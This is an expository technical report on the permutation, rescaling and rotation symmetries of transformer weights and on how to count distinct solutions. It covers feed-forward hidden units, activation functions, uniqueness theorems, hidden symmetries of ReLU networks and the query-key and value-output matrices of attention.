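# Permutation and rotation symmetries of transformer weights, and how to count distinct solutions

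## What it means for two weight settings to be the same network

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. The scores depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of text. Small language models have tens of millions of weights and large ones have billions.

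Two different weight settings can define the same network. For example, swapping two hidden units in a transformer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight setting but not the network's outputs. Hecht-Nielsen posed the problem of describing such symmetries in 1990. Transformers add a symmetry of their own, because rotating two of the matrices in an attention head together doesn't change what the head computes. Anyone counting the solutions to a training problem, or checking whether two training runs reached the same one, first has to decide how to treat these equivalent settings.

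### A transformer layer in row-vector notation

The notation here follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), which writes each token's internal representation as a row vector and multiplies it by matrices on the right. Let d be the length of these vectors, called the width of the model. An embedding matrix W_E, with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, turns a text of n tokens into row vectors x_1, …, x_n.

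Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

The attention block moves information between positions. It contains H heads, which work in parallel, and each head has four matrices: query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V of size d × d_h, and an output matrix W_O of size d_h × d. The head dimension d_h is usually d/H. To process position i, a head compares the query x_i W_Q with the key x_j W_K at every position j up to and including i, which gives the scores

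s_ij = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)ᵀ / √d_h = x_i (W_Q W_Kᵀ) x_jᵀ / √d_h.

The softmax function exponentiates the scores for a given i and divides by their total, so that they become positive proportions a_ij adding up to 1. The head's output at position i is then

Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O,

and the block adds up the outputs of its heads. Many descriptions instead join the heads' results end to end and multiply by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into one piece per head gives the same sum. The d × d matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ is the query-key product, and in the formula above the scores depend on W_Q and W_K through this product alone.

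The feed-forward block treats each position separately, using a matrix W_in of size d × m and a matrix W_out of size m × d:

FFN(x) = g(x W_in) W_out.

The function g is nonlinear and acts on each of the m entries separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry is a hidden unit, with one column of W_in as its incoming weights and one row of W_out as its outgoing weights.

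The model normalizes the residual stream before each block, so the x in the formulas for heads and hidden units is a normalized copy. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) write LayerNorm as a fixed centering matrix followed by RMSNorm and the learned scale and offset. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and applies an unembedding matrix W_U, of size d × (vocabulary size), to produce scores for the next token, called logits. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

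This layout is close to that of GPT-2, from 2019. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds newer models structurally similar to it, with a few parts replaced. Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 all use RMSNorm and rotary positions, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on token position. They also share key and value matrices among groups of heads. Their feed-forward blocks have a third matrix. In the Llama version, as described by Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, two input matrices produce two vectors, and the block multiplies them entry by entry before applying the output matrix. Some of these replacements remove symmetries, and others add them. The formulas above omit bias terms, which are constants added after a matrix multiplication, as do many recent models.

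### Functions, symmetries and orbits

A weight setting assigns a number to every weight in a network. For a network with N weights, it is a point θ in an N-dimensional weight space, and it determines a function f(·; θ) from token sequences to outputs. Two weight settings are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input.

Here, "output" means the logits. Using the probabilities instead would make a small difference, because softmax gives the same probabilities when all the logits rise by the same amount. Adding the same vector to every column of W_U therefore changes the logits but not the probabilities.

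A symmetry is a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged for every weight setting. Each symmetry has an inverse, and applying two in succession gives another symmetry, so the symmetries of an architecture form a group. The orbit of a weight setting θ is the set of all settings that these symmetries can turn θ into. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetry groups of common neural network components.

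Weight settings in different orbits can compute the same function. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a network of only two weights, f(x) = abx. For any nonzero c, replacing (a, b) with (ca, b/c) leaves the function unchanged, so this replacement is a symmetry. The weight settings with ab = 6 form a single orbit: c = 1/2 leads from (2, 3) to (1, 6), and other values of c lead to all the rest. But the settings that compute the zero function form three orbits, because no value of c leads from any of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) to another.

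All the weight settings in an orbit therefore compute the same function, but settings in different orbits may also compute that function. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) shrinks each orbit to a single point and describes the points of the resulting space as distinct functions. This is not always true. In the two-weight network, different points can represent the same function, but only on the two lines where a or b is zero, which have no area in the plane of weights.

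Such exceptions are rare in a single attention layer without rotary positions. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that any two such layers computing the same function lie in the same orbit if all head matrices have full rank and no two heads in a layer have the same query-key product. Weights drawn at random satisfy both conditions with probability 1. No such theorem was available for deep networks with softmax attention at the start of 2026, when *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) listed the question as open. An orbit count for a whole transformer may therefore overstate the number of distinct functions, but it cannot understate it.

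Trained weights also differ from random ones, and training could in principle reach the exceptional cases. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes two. A ReLU unit that is inactive on every input can have any outgoing weights, and two identical hidden units can divide their outgoing weights between them in any way that preserves the sum. Such weight settings are reducible, meaning a narrower network could compute the same function. The extra freedom exists only at those settings, so it does not count as a symmetry.

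### Agreement on every input, on the training data, and in loss

Training lowers a loss computed only on the training text. For a language model, this loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. Functionally equivalent weight settings give the same outputs on the training data, and weight settings that give the same outputs there have the same training loss. However, two weight settings can have the same training loss but different outputs on the training data, or the same outputs on the training data but different outputs elsewhere.

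In the two-weight network, if the only training input is x = 0, all weight settings agree on the training data, even though they can compute different functions. If the target is instead 2x and the loss is the squared error, settings with ab = 1 and ab = 3 have equal loss because they miss the target by the same amount in opposite directions. Their outputs still differ at every nonzero input. Zhao and colleagues give separate names to transformations that preserve the output on all inputs, the output on a given batch of data, the average over a data distribution, or only the loss. In this report, only the first kind counts as a symmetry.

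Language models show the same gap in practice. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared open Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five random seeds per size. It measured how far apart the models' next-token probabilities were on 4,662 tokens of held-out text, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Between roughly steps 256 and 2,000 of training, the loss kept falling while the models' predictions moved apart. The larger models' predictions later slowly became more similar again, but the smallest models ended training about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

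If two models' outputs diverge at all, the models are different functions, and no reordering or rotation of weights will turn one into the other. Anyone who calls separately trained networks "the same solution" has to mean something looser than functional equivalence, and needs to define it.

### Five things to count

"The number of solutions" can refer to weight settings, orbits, functions, low-loss regions joined by straight lines, or volume of weight space. If the weights of the two-weight network are limited to −1, 0 and 1, the numbers of weight settings, orbits and functions are all finite, and they differ. The only symmetries left are c = 1, which does nothing, and c = −1, which flips the sign of both weights.

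| Function | Weight settings (a, b), grouped by orbit | Settings | Orbits |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| f(x) = x | {(1, 1), (−1, −1)} | 2 | 1 |
| f(x) = −x | {(1, −1), (−1, 1)} | 2 | 1 |
| f(x) = 0 | {(1, 0), (−1, 0)}, {(0, 1), (0, −1)}, {(0, 0)} | 5 | 3 |

So there are nine weight settings, five orbits and three functions. With real-valued weights all three totals are infinite, and the useful quantity is the size of a single orbit. We measure that size by the number of weight settings in the orbit when the symmetries are reorderings, and by the orbit's dimension when they vary continuously.

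Counting low-loss regions requires a test for whether two weight settings belong together. The usual one is the loss barrier, for which Tran, Bui and colleagues give the formula

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over t from 0 to 1 of [ L(tθ_A + (1−t)θ_B) − tL(θ_A) − (1−t)L(θ_B) ],

where L is the loss. It is the greatest rise in loss along the straight line between two settings, relative to a straight interpolation between the losses at the ends. When it is about zero, the two settings have linear mode connectivity.

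This way of counting can split a single function into several solutions. Suppose the two-weight network again has real weights, with loss (ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both compute f(x) = x with zero loss, but the line between them passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 1. Counting this way can also merge different functions, since (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) compute different functions but have no barrier between them. Connectivity is also not transitive. Neighboring points on the curve ab = 1 have almost no barrier between them, yet halfway from (4, 1/4) to (1/4, 4) the product ab is about 4.5 and the loss is above 12. The number of regions therefore depends on how one groups the pairs. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) sorted fine-tuned language models into clusters. In that study, barrier height predicted accuracy on a harder test set less well than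 a related measure did, while plain distance in weight space gave very strong clusters.

Instead of counting solutions, one can measure a solution's volume, the probability that a random draw of weights lands on it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the volume of the region around a trained weight setting by following straight lines outward until the network's behavior has changed by more than a small threshold. For the 31-million-weight Pythia model, with a threshold of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, the estimated chance of drawing a point in this region from the initialization distribution is about 1 in 10^(360 million). This estimate covers the region around one copy of the network and leaves out the regions around copies that lie beyond a barrier.

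We need a probability distribution here because ordinary volume can be infinite. In the two-weight network, the settings with ab between 0.9 and 1.1 form strips that extend forever along the axes, narrowing as they go, and their total area is infinite. Scherlis and Belrose found infinite volumes in real networks too.

If every weight is either 1 or −1, volume becomes a plain count again. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how many weight settings of such networks, the smallest with 75,958 weights, reach each combination of training and test accuracy on small image datasets. They then compared the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training images perfectly with the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. Their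 estimates count every reordered copy of a network separately, which is correct for predicting what a random draw would find but overcounts distinct functions.

For transformers, two questions are how much the symmetries inflate a naive count that treats every weight setting as a separate solution, and whether they bring identical solutions closer together in weight space. In the two-weight network, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1.1) compute nearly the same function but lie 2.9 apart. Flipping both signs of the second gives (1, 1.1), which is only 0.1 from the first. Choosing the closest equivalent copy in this way is called alignment, and the resulting distance is the aligned distance. Two settings in the same orbit have an aligned distance of zero by definition, so the remaining questions are how far apart the copies lie before alignment and whether there are ever enough of them to lie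 close together.

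## Reordering hidden units in feed-forward layers

A feed-forward block computes its hidden units separately and then adds up their contributions, so the order of the units makes no difference. With bias terms b_in of length m and b_out of length d, the block is

FFN(x) = g(x W_in + b_in) W_out + b_out.

An m × m permutation matrix P, with a single 1 in each row and column, describes a reordering of the m hidden units. Multiplying a row vector by P on the right shuffles its entries. Multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ puts them back, so P Pᵀ is the identity matrix. Now replace the weights by

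W_in′ = W_in P,  b_in′ = b_in P,  W_out′ = Pᵀ W_out,

and leave b_out alone. The vector that enters g changes from z = x W_in + b_in to zP. Because g applies the same function to every entry, shuffling before g has the same effect as shuffling after it: g(zP) = g(z)P. The output is therefore

g(zP) Pᵀ W_out + b_out = g(z) P Pᵀ W_out + b_out = g(z) W_out + b_out,

as before. The argument works for any activation function g, as long as all the units share it. It also works in each layer independently, because W_out′ undoes the shuffle before the block adds anything to the residual stream.

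The network f(x) = 2 relu(x) + 3 relu(−x) has one input and two hidden units, with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (2, 3). Swapping the units gives incoming weights (−1, 1) and outgoing weights (3, 2), so the network computes 3 relu(−x) + 2 relu(x). This is the same function, but the weights have changed from (1, −1, 2, 3) to (−1, 1, 3, 2), which differs in every coordinate. Swapping only the incoming weights would change the function to 2 relu(−x) + 3 relu(x), which equals 3 at x = 1 instead of 2. Averaging the two equivalent settings also changes the function, because the incoming weights cancel and the output is always zero.

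### Why a general rotation fails

A rotation matrix R also satisfies R Rᵀ = I, so replacing P with R preserves the product W_in W_out. But it generally changes the block's output, because the block applies g between the two matrices. In the two-unit example, the 45-degree rotation with rows (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2 changes the incoming weights to (0, −√2) and the outgoing weights to (5/√2, 1/√2). The first unit is now always zero, and the second contributes relu(−√2 x)/√2, so the network computes relu(−x). Its output falls from 2 to 0 at x = 1 and from 3 to 1 at x = −1. Without the ReLU, the original and rotated networks would both compute −x.

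For a matrix A to work in place of P at every weight setting, there has to be a matrix B such that g(zA) = g(z)B for every vector z. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of such matrices A the intertwiner group of the activation, and work it out for a range of activations. For smooth activations, a short calculation shows how small this group is. Entry j of the condition is

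g(z_1 A_1j + … + z_m A_mj) = g(z_1) B_1j + … + g(z_m) B_mj.

Each term on the right depends on only one of the z's, so differentiating with respect to z_1 and then z_2 gives zero. On the left, the same two derivatives give A_1j A_2j g″(z_1 A_1j + … + z_m A_mj). Unless the graph of g is a straight line, A_1j or A_2j must be zero. The same holds for every other pair of entries, so each column of A has at most one nonzero entry, and an invertible matrix of this kind is a permutation matrix times a diagonal one. The conclusion also holds for ReLU, although it isn't smooth. If a column of A had two nonzero entries, the left side would have a kink along a slanted line, but the right side has kinks only where some z_i is zero.

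Zhao and colleagues list two kinds of layer, neither used in standard feed-forward blocks, that allow more symmetries. A layer with no activation allows any invertible matrix to be applied to its hidden units. A layer with a radial activation, which multiplies the vector z by a factor that depends only on z's length, allows any rotation.

### What each activation adds

The diagonal part of A multiplies a unit's input by a number c. This is a symmetry if the activation function g satisfies g(ct) = k g(t) for every t and some nonzero k, because dividing the unit's outgoing weights by k then cancels the change. The possible values of c depend on g.

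| Activation | Identity | Extra freedom at each hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | tanh(−t) = −tanh(t) | Flip the signs of the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights |
| ReLU | relu(ct) = c relu(t) for c > 0 | Multiply the incoming weights and bias by c and divide the outgoing weights by c |
| GELU | none | none |

In the two-unit example, rescaling the first unit by c = 2 turns (1, −1, 2, 3) into (2, −1, 1, 3). Each unit can be rescaled independently, so a ReLU layer with m hidden units has an m-dimensional family of equivalent settings in addition to the permutations.

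GELU, the activation in GPT-2, multiplies t by Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. It is close to t for large positive t and close to zero for large negative t, so GELU(ct) = k GELU(t) can hold for all t only if c is positive and k equals c. The condition then reduces to Φ(ct) = Φ(t), which holds for all t only if c = 1. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus et al., 2025) therefore gives a GELU feed-forward layer only permutation symmetry.

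The three-matrix blocks of newer models, called gated layers, bring back a continuous symmetry. The common SwiGLU version computes

(silu(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_up) W_down,

where silu(t) = t/(1 + e^(−t)) and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit now has a column in both W_gate and W_up. According to *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026), a permutation has to reorder both sets of columns together, along with the rows of W_down. The vector x W_up doesn't pass through silu, so multiplying one of its entries by c multiplies that unit's contribution by c. As Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, point out, one can multiply W_up on the right by any invertible diagonal matrix and cancel the change in W_down. The factors can be negative, so this includes sign flips.

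W_gate can't be rescaled in this way, because silu(ct) isn't a constant multiple of silu(t) unless c = 1. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) finds that a SwiGLU layer has as many independent rescalings as a ReLU layer with the same number of hidden units, but they act on a different pair of matrices.

The condition g(zA) = g(z)B doesn't cover every symmetry of sigmoid units. The sigmoid function satisfies sigmoid(−t) = 1 − sigmoid(t), which includes an extra constant. In their textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) note that flipping the signs of a sigmoid unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights still leaves the network's function unchanged if the next layer's biases absorb this constant. Proving that a list of symmetries is complete therefore requires ruling out every other way for two weight settings to compute the same function.

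### Uniqueness theorems for tanh networks

Hecht-Nielsen asked whether the known symmetries account for all functionally equivalent weight settings. Sussmann answered this in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Reed and Marks explain that the function of such a network determines its weights up to permutations and sign flips if the network is irreducible, meaning that no narrower network could compute the same function.

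Suppose two irreducible tanh networks compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a sum of terms of the form v tanh(x w + b), plus a constant, that equals zero for every x. Nonconstant functions tanh(x w + b) are linearly independent of one another and of the constants, unless two of them have the same w and b up to a common sign. Each unit in one network must therefore cancel against a unit in the other, so the two units have the same weights up to a sign flip.

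Kurková and Kainen's *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks* (1994) also studies a single hidden layer but allows a much broader class of activations. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe these activations as asymptotically constant, meaning that they level off for large inputs. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, GELU or SiLU, which grow without limit. Another theorem in the survey, by Albertini and Sontag, requires the activation g to satisfy g(0) = 0, g′(0) ≠ 0 and g″(0) = 0. GELU meets the first two conditions but not the third, since its second derivative at zero is about 0.8.

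For deep tanh networks, Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, announced a uniqueness theorem in 1993. It has these conditions:

- No weight or bias is zero.
- The biases within a layer all have different absolute values.
- If a unit feeds two units in the next layer, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction with a small denominator, where "small" depends on the width of the layer.

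If two networks meet these conditions and have the same outputs, they have the same number of layers, the same widths, and the same weights up to permutations and sign flips. Fefferman's full proof appeared in 1994 as *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*.

The proof reduces the problem to networks with one input and one output, then lets the input t take complex values. Over the complex numbers, tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points called poles. For a unit tanh(wt + b) in the first hidden layer, the spacing and position of the poles determine w and b up to a common sign. Near each of these poles, the inputs to the second hidden layer grow without limit, so each unit in that layer has infinitely many poles there. The poles of the second layer therefore accumulate around those of the first, and the same happens at each later layer. The number of levels gives the depth of the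 network, and the pattern at each level gives the weights. The proof assumes the condition on ratios because evenly spaced sets can be impossible to tell apart once they are combined. For example, the odd and even integers together form a single evenly spaced set with half the spacing.

Fefferman's conditions hold for almost all weight settings, but they exclude networks with missing connections (zero weights). According to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026), Vlačić and Bölcskei later settled the question for tanh networks of any architecture and found no symmetries that act across several layers at once.

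### Weight space as copies of one wedge

These symmetries divide the weight space of a tanh network into identical regions. In a hidden layer with biases b_1, …, b_m, sign flips can make all the biases positive, and a permutation can then sort them so that 0 < b_1 < b_2 < … < b_m. Unless two biases have the same absolute value or one of them is zero, exactly one equivalent copy of each weight setting satisfies these inequalities. The inequalities define a wedge, and the rest of weight space consists of copies of it. With two hidden units, the plane of possible biases splits into eight 45-degree wedges, and with ten units there are about 3.7 billion wedges.

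In *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) derived regions of this kind for tanh networks with several layers. They also showed that all copies of an optimal weight setting lie on one sphere, because permutations and sign flips don't change the sum of the squared weights. ReLU rescaling does change this sum, so the equivalent copies of a ReLU network lie on spheres of different sizes.

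A training algorithm could search only one wedge. Reed and Marks mention a test on a very small problem, the exclusive-or of two inputs, in which this restriction cut the search time of simulated annealing by about half. They see no benefit for gradient descent, which they say stays in its starting region anyway. However, gradient descent can leave the wedge above by moving b_1 past b_2 while the other weights of the two units differ, and the network's function doesn't jump when this happens.

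### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

The linear independence behind Sussmann's theorem fails for ReLU, because relu(t) − relu(−t) = t. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias changes its output by a linear function of its input, plus a constant. If several units are reversed together, these linear functions can cancel. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three hidden units:

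relu(x_1 + x_2 − 2) + relu(−x_1 − 1) + relu(−x_2 − 1) − 6
= relu(−x_1 − x_2 + 2) + relu(x_1 + 1) + relu(x_2 + 1) − 10.

Reversing all three units changes their sum by (x_1 + x_2 − 2) + (−x_1 − 1) + (−x_2 − 1) = −4, which the output bias absorbs. No permutation or positive rescaling turns the original network into the reversed one. Ramakrishnan proves that, for one hidden layer, this identity is the only source of equivalences beyond the obvious ones. It matters only when the linear functions cancel exactly, which has probability zero for randomly drawn weights.

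With more hidden layers, the exceptions take up a positive share of weight space. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call them hidden symmetries, although each one works only at some weight settings. The paper describes four ways in which they arise:

- **A unit is always inactive.** From the second hidden layer on, every input to a unit is the output of a ReLU and so can't be negative. If the unit's incoming weights and bias are all negative, its output is always zero, and small changes to those weights have no effect.
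- **Two connected units are never active together.** For example, relu(relu(−x) + w relu(x) − 1) is the same function for every w ≤ 0. When x is positive, the outer unit is off, and when x is negative, w multiplies zero.
- **A later unit erases earlier detail.** The earlier layers may compute a complicated function in some region of inputs, but if the later unit is off throughout that region, the weights that matter only there can change freely.
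- **A layer's outputs lie in a flat subspace.** The incoming weights of the next layer can then change in any way that makes no difference on that subspace.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, add a mechanism based on the identity in Ramakrishnan's example. When the inputs to a layer can't be negative, a unit whose incoming weights and bias are all positive is always active, so it acts as a linear function. Such units can absorb the linear change left over from reversing another unit, so the original weights no longer need to cancel exactly. They also construct networks that have a hidden symmetry as a whole even though no two consecutive layers have one.

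Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are by measuring the functional dimension of random networks, which is the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can alter the function. Rescaling removes one dimension per hidden unit, so the maximum is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. For each architecture, which had an input dimension equal to its hidden width, they drew 5,000 weight settings and counted how many reached the maximum.

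| Weight matrices in the network | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries were therefore more common in deeper networks and less common in wider ones. When the input dimension stayed at 5 while the hidden layers grew, the advantage of width disappeared. These percentages may understate how many networks reach the maximum, because the method tests only a finite sample of inputs. Reaching the maximum rules out only continuous freedom, so a network could still have separate equivalent copies elsewhere, like the two in Ramakrishnan's example.

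Grigsby and colleagues also proved that a positive share of weight settings has no hidden symmetries, provided no hidden layer is narrower than the input. Ramakrishnan's example contradicts a lemma they used in the proof. However, in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), Grillo and Montúfar later proved a more general result that requires only the input and every hidden layer to have width at least two. They also found open regions of weight space where the network has continuous hidden symmetries even though no smaller version could compute the same function. Irreducibility is therefore not enough to make a ReLU network's weights unique, although it is enough for the networks in Sussmann's theorem.

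There is now a complete description of when deep ReLU networks are equivalent, but it is much more complicated than a list of permutations and rescalings. Zhang and Bölcskei translate each network into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. Apart from degenerate cases, two networks agree for all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when one formula can be rewritten as the other using the logic's axioms. The rewriting can change the number of layers and units along the way, so it doesn't directly give the number of equivalent weight settings within one architecture.

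In a transformer, each feed-forward block has only one hidden layer, and its inputs can be negative, so several of the mechanisms found in deep networks don't apply within a block. But normalization limits the length of those inputs, so a ReLU unit with a sufficiently negative bias is never active. GELU and SiLU units can't become permanently inactive, because their output is exactly zero only when their pre-activation is zero.

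GELU and SiLU satisfy the same identity as ReLU, f(x) − f(−x) = x, as *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* notes for GELU, so special weight settings still have extra copies. For example, gelu(x + 1) − gelu(x − 1) equals gelu(−x − 1) − gelu(−x + 1) + 2. As in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this works only because the linear parts cancel exactly. In a SwiGLU layer, reversing the sign of a unit's gate weights instead leaves behind a product of two linear functions, and these products would have to cancel across units.

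## Rotating queries against keys in attention

An attention head has no nonlinearity between its query and key matrices, so its scores depend on them only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product and therefore give the same scores. In a feed-forward block, an activation function sits between the two weight matrices, so permutations are almost the only changes to them that preserve the block's output.

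Let A be any invertible d_h × d_h matrix, and replace the weights by

W_Q′ = W_Q A,  W_K′ = W_K (A⁻¹)ᵀ.

The new query-key product is W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ, so the attention scores stay the same for every input. When A is a rotation R, (R⁻¹)ᵀ = R, so the same rotation applies to both queries and keys.

Suppose a head with d_h = 2 produces the query q = (1, 2) and the key k = (3, 1). Leaving out the constant factor 1/√d_h, the score is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. Rotating both vectors by 90° counterclockwise gives (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the score is still 2 + 3 = 5. Rotating only the query would change the score to −5. Multiplying the entries of q by 2 and 1/2 and the entries of k by 1/2 and 2 gives (2, 1) and (1.5, 2), and the score is again 3 + 2 = 5. This change isn't a rotation, because it alters the length of k and the angle between the two vectors.

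The matrix A has d_h² entries, so each head has a d_h²-dimensional family of equivalent query and key matrices. If the first d_h rows of W_Q form an invertible block, setting A to the inverse of that block turns the block into the identity matrix and uses up this freedom. The smallest GPT-2 has d = 768 and d_h = 64, so this would fix 4,096 of the 49,152 query weights in each head at 0 or 1 without changing the function.

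So the lengths of keys and the angles between them aren't properties of the function. The keys (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. After the scaling above they become (1.5, 2) and (0.5, 6), with a cosine similarity of 0.85, but the attention scores stay the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this affects KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys. KeyDiff uses cosine similarity to choose which keys to discard, so it can discard different keys in two functionally equivalent models. They propose comparing two keys by the mean squared change in score when one replaces the other, which is the same for all functionally equivalent models.

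### What weight decay fixes

Most training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Functionally equivalent weight settings have the same loss but can have different sums, so weight decay favors those with smaller sums.

In the example, q and k can serve as the weight matrices of a head whose input is a single number (d = 1). Their squared entries add up to 5 + 10 = 15. The quarter turn leaves this total at 15, because rotations preserve lengths, but the scaling lowers it to 5 + 6.25 = 11.25. The lowest possible total is 10, because |q|² + |k|² is never less than twice the score. The total reaches 10 when q and k are the same vector of length √5, which can point in any direction.

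The same thing happens with full-sized matrices. Write ‖W‖² for the sum of the squared entries of W, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a small change A = I + εX, the total ‖W_Q A‖² + ‖W_K (A⁻¹)ᵀ‖² changes, to first order, by

2ε tr[(W_Qᵀ W_Q − W_Kᵀ W_K) X].

At a minimum this has to vanish for every matrix X, so

W_Qᵀ W_Q = W_Kᵀ W_K.

There is only one such minimum up to rotation. The sum of squared weights is tr(W_Qᵀ W_Q S) + tr(W_Kᵀ W_K S⁻¹), which depends on A only through S = AAᵀ. If both weight matrices have full rank, this expression is strictly convex in S, so a single S minimizes it. Two matrices A with the same AAᵀ differ only by a rotation. Minimizing the squared weights therefore removes the stretching part of the symmetry and leaves the rotations free. With d_h = 64, the dimension of the family falls from 4,096 to 2,016. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026)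 gives the same reason for working with rotations instead of general invertible maps.

Gradient descent with very small steps and weight decay would reach this balance. The loss depends only on the query-key product, so its gradient changes W_Qᵀ W_Q and W_Kᵀ W_K by equal amounts. Only weight decay affects the difference between them, shrinking it exponentially toward zero. Language models usually train with AdamW, which behaves this way only roughly. AdamW also shrinks all the weights by a common factor, but it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. The changes to W_Qᵀ W_Q and W_Kᵀ W_K are then no longer equal, and each step can push the matrices out of balance again.

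The balanced total is twice the sum of the singular values of the query-key product, and penalizing that sum is a standard way to encourage low rank. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) found that weight decay significantly reduced the rank of the query-key and value-output products. It also found, in line with earlier work, that low rank can harm a language model's performance. If the rank of a product falls below d_h, some of its factorizations cannot be reached through any map A, so A accounts for all the freedom only when the rank is d_h.

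### Values, outputs and the order of heads

The value and output matrices have a symmetry of the same kind. A head's output at position i is Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O. The attention proportions a_ij are single numbers that mix positions without mixing the coordinates within a vector, so any invertible matrix B cancels in

W_V′ = W_V B,  W_O′ = B⁻¹ W_O.

B can be different in every head and doesn't depend on A. Minimizing the squared weights gives W_Vᵀ W_V = W_O W_Oᵀ and again leaves only rotations. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) derived the rotations for both pairs of matrices in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* and used them to match models before merging.

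These identities assume exact arithmetic, and rounding the weights can make functionally equivalent settings behave differently. Bento and Seabra learned rotations that make models easier to compress to 4-bit numbers. They rotated the value and output matrices, and also the feed-forward activations, which requires an extra multiplication at run time. They tested a fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights on a single 2,048-token passage, measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Without compression, perplexity was 9.56 with or without the rotations. With 4-bit weights, it was 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 without them.

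A layer adds up the outputs of its H heads, so all H! orderings of the heads compute the same function, provided each head's four matrices move together. For the 12 heads in a layer of the smallest GPT-2, this gives about 479 million orderings. Reordering the d_h coordinates inside a head adds no new symmetries, since a permutation matrix is already a rotation. Rotations that mix coordinates from different heads generally change the function, because each head applies its own softmax.

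### Biases that make no difference

GPT-2 also adds bias vectors to its queries, keys, values and attention outputs. A and B act on the query, key and value biases just as they act on the matrices: b_Q becomes b_Q A, b_K becomes b_K (A⁻¹)ᵀ, and b_V becomes b_V B. Two of the biases have additional freedom.

Expanding the score with biases gives

(x_i W_Q + b_Q)(x_j W_K + b_K)ᵀ = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ + b_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ + (x_i W_Q + b_Q) b_Kᵀ.

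The last term contains the key bias but doesn't depend on j, so it adds the same number to every score at position i and doesn't change the softmax output. The key bias can therefore take any value without affecting the function. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proves this. The key bias adds d_h free dimensions per head.

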